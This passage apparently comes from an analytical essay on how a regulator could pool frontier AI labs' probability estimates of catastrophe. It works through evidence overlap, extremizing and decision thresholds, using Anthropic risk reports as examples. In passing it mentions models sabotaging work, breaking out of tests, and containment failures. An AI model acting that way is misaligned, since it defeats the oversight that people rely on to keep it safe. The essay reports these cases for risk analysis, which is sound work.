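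The findings are independent evidence about whether the problem is general, but not about catastrophe, because they bear on catastrophe only through that question. Suppose the step has an 8% chance of ending in catastrophe if the problem is general and a 2% chance if it isn't. If the two cases are equally likely on public evidence, the public estimate is 5%. The next table shows how the right estimate changes.

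| Findings known | Probability that the problem is general | Right estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.0% |
| One | 82% | 6.9% |
| Two | 95% | 7.7% |
| Three | 99% | 7.9% |

Each lab knows only its own finding, so each reports 6.9%. The correct pooled estimate is 7.9%, and no number of further findings of this kind could raise it above 8%. Treating the three reports as entirely separate evidence gives 12.9%, even when correctly measuring from the public estimate of 5%. The pooler should extremize by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 3, roughly what an overlap of 0.5 would justify, even though no lab has seen another's finding.

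The answer would differ if the labs had found problems at separate points in a chain of events, such as the escape attempt and containment failure in the earlier example. Such findings can reinforce each other much more than three reports of the same failure can.

Publicity also affects which findings the pooler hears about. A lab may search its records because a rival has just disclosed a failure. The result is still new evidence, since the search could have found nothing. But a lab that finds a problem has more reason to announce it than one that finds nothing. Three announcements of the same failure therefore give a regulator weaker evidence if ten labs searched than if only three did.

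### A range for the overlap

Nobody has measured how much evidence the labs share, so any figure is a judgement. We can make it less arbitrary by dividing a lab's evidence into three kinds, giving each a weight, and estimating how much of each kind a rival has also used. The next table does this for three views of how much weight private evidence should get.

| Kind of evidence | Proportion a rival has also used | Weight if private evidence matters a lot | Middle | Weight if it matters little |
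|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published research, system cards, disclosed incidents | 95% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Outside testers' results and confidential exchanges | 50% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| The lab's unreleased models, training details and undisclosed incidents | 20% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| **Overlap** | | **0.58** | **0.70** | **0.81** |
| **Overlap if separate private findings often answer the same question** | | **0.70** | **0.77** | **0.84** |

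The first proportion is below 100% because labs can rely on different parts of the same literature. The second is 50% because outside testers publish their main conclusions but often have to leave out much of the evidence. The third is above zero because information leaks, staff drop hints, and labs publish some conclusions without the data. The last row raises the third proportion to 50%, consistent with the example of the three labs whose models all broke out of tests.

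A reasonable range for the overlap in late 2026 is therefore 0.6 to 0.85. The most likely value is about 0.75, which would justify little extremizing. The weights are the weakest part of the calculation, and they depend on the step being assessed. The overlap should be near the top of the range for the release of a model that outsiders have already tested, but it could be below 0.6 for the internal use of a model that only one lab has seen.

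The delays provide a rough check. Suppose a lab bases its estimate on evidence that arrived evenly over the past year, and every finding becomes public after three months. The most recent quarter of the evidence is then always private, so the overlap is 0.75. That figure is too low if much of the evidence is public from the start, and too high if labs never disclose some of it.

The estimated overlap in the labs' evidence would rise if METR's teams at Anthropic and OpenAI issued fuller reports, or if Forum members exchanged evidence about loss of control as well as jailbreaks. Repeating the 2025 exercise on unreleased models would raise it a lot. METR tentatively plans another industry-wide assessment for late 2026, and its effect on the overlap will depend on how much the companies let METR publish.

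The labs' evidence would overlap less if the gap between their internal and released models grew. It would also overlap less if the labs began to train their models in very different ways, because their private findings would then be about the same questions less often. The labs' reasons for secrecy also get stronger as AI does more of their research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by arguing that publishing what drives the acceleration could show others how to go faster.

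A regulator could replace the guessed weights with better ones by asking each lab, in confidence, for the ten findings that moved its estimate most, and then checking how many of them the other labs knew. If a typical lab's rivals knew seven of the ten, and the findings mattered about equally, the overlap would be around 0.7. METR could run this check without showing one lab's findings to another, if its agreements with the labs allow it.

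### Before and after a disclosure

Even a well-measured overlap would soon be out of date, because every disclosure turns private evidence into shared evidence. Suppose an undisclosed incident makes up a tenth of one lab's evidence, and rivals have already used 20% of that tenth. If publishing the incident raises that figure to 95%, the overlap rises by about 0.08. It then falls again as the lab learns new things about its next model.

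The timing of disclosure also affects the pooled estimate. Suppose three labs put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, 5% and 10%, the public estimate is 4%, and the lab at 10% knows of an incident that doubles the odds. When it discloses the incident, the other two labs double their odds, and their estimates rise to 3.9% and 9.5%. The next table shows what the regulator gets before and after the disclosure.

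| Method | Before the disclosure | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of log odds | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Factor of 3, measured from the current public estimate | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Factor of 3, still measured from the old public estimate of 4% | 6.4% | 22% |

The incident also doubles the odds of the public estimate, raising it to 7.7%. If the rest of the labs' private evidence is separate, the second method correctly gives the same answer on both dates, because the labs' combined evidence hasn't changed. The plain average rises because two more labs have used the incident. The last method counts the incident three times and more than triples the estimate.

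A regulator should therefore collect all the labs' estimates on the same date and ask each lab to list the incidents it considered. If a lab discloses something important before the regulator has finished, the labs need to update their estimates, and the regulator needs a new public estimate to go with them.

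## Are the labs' estimates the kind that extremizing assumes?

Knowing how much evidence the labs share isn't enough to choose an extremizing factor. The formulas also assume that each lab gives an honest, calibrated probability of the same event.

### Verdicts in words

Anthropic states its verdicts on catastrophic risk in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from February, covers the company's activities as a whole. The report rates the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models "very low but not negligible", and gives the same rating to the risk that its models help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. It rates the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk for new kinds of chemical or biological weapon "low", with substantial uncertainty about the latter.

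A model's risk can change while its verbal rating stays the same. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the alignment risk (roughly, the risk that the model pursues aims its developers didn't intend) "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. On 24 July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared that model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had also rated "very low", and reported no new concerning alignment properties. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

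Anthropic's August risk report splits the expected harm from misaligned models into several terms, and each term into factors, but it rates them with phrases such as "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied. Expected harm also combines the probability of a catastrophe with its size, so two labs could both report a low risk when one has in mind a 1% chance of a million deaths and the other a 0.1% chance of ten million.

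Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the companies check whether a model has reached a defined level of dangerous ability and add safeguards if it has. These levels describe what a model could do or help someone do, not the probability of catastrophe.

None of these verdicts is a probability for a defined step, so a regulator that wanted figures like 2%, 5% and 10% would have to ask for them. Some unpublished numbers may already exist, because Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage when it chooses which threats to prioritise.

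The regulator could instead guess the number behind each word, but extremizing would magnify any error in the guess. Suppose three labs all report "very low" and the regulator extremizes their pooled estimate away from 50% by a factor of 2.5. The result is about 1 in 98,000 if the regulator takes "very low" to mean 1%, and about 1 in 32 million if it takes the phrase to mean 0.1%. The two readings differ by a factor of 10 before extremizing and more than 300 afterwards.

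### Different events

A company's assessment of its own models can differ greatly from its chief executive's view of AI in general without contradicting it. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go very badly with AI at about 25%. The next month, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Amodei's estimate covered AI as a whole, with no end date, while the report covered a few existing models.

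In its February report, Anthropic distinguished two kinds of risk. *Marginal* risk is what its systems add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. *Absolute* risk is what the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Anthropic thought its conclusion about sabotage held for both.

A regulator would have trouble pooling either kind of estimate. If three labs each report a marginal risk, the regulator should add the figures, at least roughly, instead of averaging them, because each is a separate contribution to the total. If they each report an absolute risk, each figure describes a different hypothetical industry in which every lab is like the one reporting. Anthropic's ratings also leave out the risk that its progress speeds up rivals with weaker safeguards, which it treats as a separate caveat.

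The event being estimated can be unclear even within one document. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and revised it three days later, clarifying that some passages concerned only failures like those it had found in that model, rather than all future alignment risks. A reader of the first version could have taken those passages to cover a much larger risk.

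To see how much this matters, suppose each of the three labs estimates the chance that its own next model causes a catastrophe, and they answer 2%, 5% and 10%. If the three catastrophes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90) = 16.2%

If the three answers are pooled as estimates of the same event, their average is 4.7%, and extremizing by a factor of 2.5 lowers it to 0.05%. That is about 300 times lower than the 16.2% chance of at least one catastrophe if the catastrophes are independent. If they tend to happen together, the chance is smaller than 16.2%, but it can't be below 10%, the risk from the most dangerous model. The lab that said 2% was reassured only about its own model, so its answer is no reason to lower the estimates for the others.

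The period an estimate covers matters just as much. Suppose one lab puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% for its next model, and another puts it at 20% for all labs' models between now and 2050. The labs could agree, because 45 models that each have an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe carry a combined risk of 20%. Averaging the two estimates in log odds gives 3.4%, and extremizing that by a factor of 2 gives 0.13%, which is about a quarter of the lower estimate and wrong for both events.

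### Bias, information and noise

Suppose the regulator gets three probabilities for the same event. Satopää and colleagues provide a way to think about what could still be wrong with them. In their model, a forecaster picks up signals, some of which are relevant to the event and some of which aren't, and can't fully tell them apart. Let Z be the total of all the relevant signals that exist, so that the event happens if Z is positive, and let X be the total of the signals that the forecaster has picked up. Over many questions,

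bias = average of X − average of Z

information = covariance of X and Z

noise = variance of X − covariance of X and Z

Covariance measures how much two quantities move together. *Bias* is a consistent lean in one direction, *information* is the part of the forecaster's variation that follows the truth, and *noise* is the rest of that variation. Forecasters in this model don't know that they have any bias or noise, so they turn X into a probability in the same way as in the Gaussian partial information model, without allowing for either.

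Satopää and colleagues used this to work out why averaging helps. For forecasts that untrained people made 30 days before the answer was known, averaging the probabilities reduced noise, which improved the Brier score by about 0.07. It also increased bias and lost some information, which worsened the score by about 0.02, so the net gain was about 0.05. Averaging the probits avoided nearly all of that 0.02 penalty, but it still improved accuracy only by reducing noise.

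Suppose each lab's log odds are the sum of the public estimate, the lab's private evidence, a bias that all three labs share, and the lab's own noise. The next table shows what happens when a pooler averages the log odds and then extremizes by a factor of 3, which triples the average's distance from the correct public estimate. The labs' private evidence is entirely separate, so a factor of 3 would be right if there were no bias or noise.

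| Part of each lab's estimate | Effect on the average | Effect after extremizing by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | Counts for a third of what it should | Counts in full |
| Shared bias that halves the odds | Halves the odds | Divides the odds by 8 |
| Separate noise that typically changes the odds by a factor of 2 | Typically changes them by a factor of 1.5 | Typically changes them by a factor of 3.3 |

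Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that the labs share, so extremizing triples it in log odds. Averaging cancels some of the noise, but extremizing then makes the estimate noisier than any single lab's. So extremizing corrects for unpooled information but magnifies shared bias and noise. No pooling rule that uses only the labs' estimates can detect a bias they all share.

The exception is a shared bias towards the reference point. Extremizing reduces this bias, as it did for the tournament's more distant questions. It would help if the labs exaggerated small risks but do harm if they understated them.

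Satopää and colleagues found that simple averaging of superforecasters' estimates did as well as methods fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, except on questions close to resolution. This suggests that most of the superforecasters' remaining disagreement was noise. For questions far from resolution, the researchers recommend giving forecasters relevant base rates and then averaging their probits.

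Satopää and colleagues also describe an electronics company where a team collected information from the departments, and every department then forecast demand from the same information. When forecasters share their information before forecasting, extremizing has little to add. Labs could do the same with evidence they are willing to disclose, but not with the secrets that make their estimates differ most.

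### Reasons to understate a risk

The labs have commercial reasons to report low risks, since a high estimate could delay a product or bring in a regulator. Anthropic says one benefit of staying among the leading developers is that it can advise policymakers when other companies "might be downplaying the risks". But Anthropic has a similar conflict of interest. It concluded that its work passes a cost-benefit test partly because the work keeps the company in a position to do good, so it counts its own success as a benefit.

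If all three labs halved the odds they believed before reporting 2%, 5% and 10%, their real estimates would be 3.9%, 9.5% and 18%. Averaging these in log odds would give 9.0%, about twice the same average of the reported estimates. If a pooler then extremized the reported average by a factor of 2.5, the halving alone would make the pooled odds too low by a factor of 5.7.

Outside reviewers make it harder to understate a risk. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, then assessed changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. Anthropic has also published findings that made the company look worse. In August, it disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, and downgraded one of its February verdicts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats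 with its bioweapon filters off*.

The filters are a better example of overconfidence than of dishonesty. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is, Anthropic's February report listed real-time filters among the main safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons, and the company hadn't yet noticed the gap. A lab can report exactly what it believes and still be too confident because it doesn't know about its own mistakes, and Anthropic's rivals couldn't have told it about this one.

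Baron and colleagues point out that all the known biases lead to overconfidence, and could reduce or reverse the effect that makes extremizing useful. If the labs overrate the strength of their evidence, so that their log odds are 1.5 times as far from zero as they should be, the right extremizing factor from 50% is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Applying it raises the labs' average from 4.7% to 11.8%.

Extremizing can also undo a revision that a lab made for good reasons. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explained that the move from "very low" to "low" reflected increased uncertainty after the recent incidents. Suppose this move was from 1% to 3% and all three labs made it. Extremizing 3% away from 50% by a factor of 2.5 gives 0.017%, so the regulator would end up with a figure about 60 times lower than the original 1%, even though the labs had become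 more worried. Pooling can't settle Anthropic's new doubts, because they concerned how its own models behave, which its rivals probably know less about.

### A tolerance of 1%

With a tolerance of 1%, the regulator blocks the three labs' step at their plain average of 4.7% and allows it at 0.05%.

Extremizing factors chosen for their Brier scores are a poor guide to this decision. Baron and colleagues argue that the forecasts with the best Brier scores are also the best for decisions if people's thresholds for acting are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Fewer than one in twenty such decisions would change if the risk were 4.7% rather than 0.05%, but a regulator with a 1% tolerance would always decide differently.

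A tolerance of 1% implies a view about costs. Suppose blocking the step costs 1 unit, in lost benefits and wasted work, and a catastrophe costs 100 units. Allowing a step with risk p then has an expected cost of 100 × p, which is more than 1 whenever p is above 1%. The regulator can make two mistakes:

- **It extremizes when 4.7% is right.** It allows the step, with an expected cost of 4.7 instead of 1, so the mistake costs 3.7.
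- **It fails to extremize when 0.05% is right.** It blocks the step, at a cost of 1 instead of 0.05, so the mistake costs 0.95.

Extremizing wrongly causes about four times as much loss as the opposite mistake. If these are the only two possible answers, the regulator should allow the step only if it is at least 80% sure that 0.05% is right. The next table shows how this threshold changes with the loss from blocking the step.

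| Cost of blocking (a catastrophe costs 100) | Tolerance | Decision at 4.7% | Decision at 0.05% | How sure of 0.05% the regulator must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | Block | Allow | 97% |
| 1 | 1% | Block | Allow | 80% |
| 3 | 3% | Block | Allow | 36% |
| 5 | 5% | Allow | Allow | It makes no difference |

Needless delay does harm too, and anyone who thinks that harm is large has a fair objection to always using the plain average. If blocking does 3 units of harm, a 36% chance that the extremized figure is right is enough to allow the step. Anthropic claims that AI could bring vast benefits, and a delay would postpone them. Anthropic also says faster development might reduce the risk by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian governments, and by bringing very advanced AI before computing hardware is as plentiful as it might later be, which would limit how suddenly AI then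 improves.

But the same list includes ways speed adds to the risk, such as leaving less time for safety research and regulation, and Anthropic doesn't think it is obvious which effects are larger. If a year's delay gave researchers time to make the step safer, the loss from blocking could be much less than 1 unit. A regulator can also lift a block when better evidence arrives, but it can't undo a step that has gone wrong.

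A delay may also fail to prevent the catastrophe if another lab takes the same step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival outside the regulator's control will do so, with the same risk. Blocking then removes only half the risk, while the losses from delay stay the same, so the regulator's tolerance should rise from 1% to 2%. If the chance is 80%, the tolerance should rise to 5%, and the regulator would allow the step at the labs' plain average of 4.7%, without extremizing.
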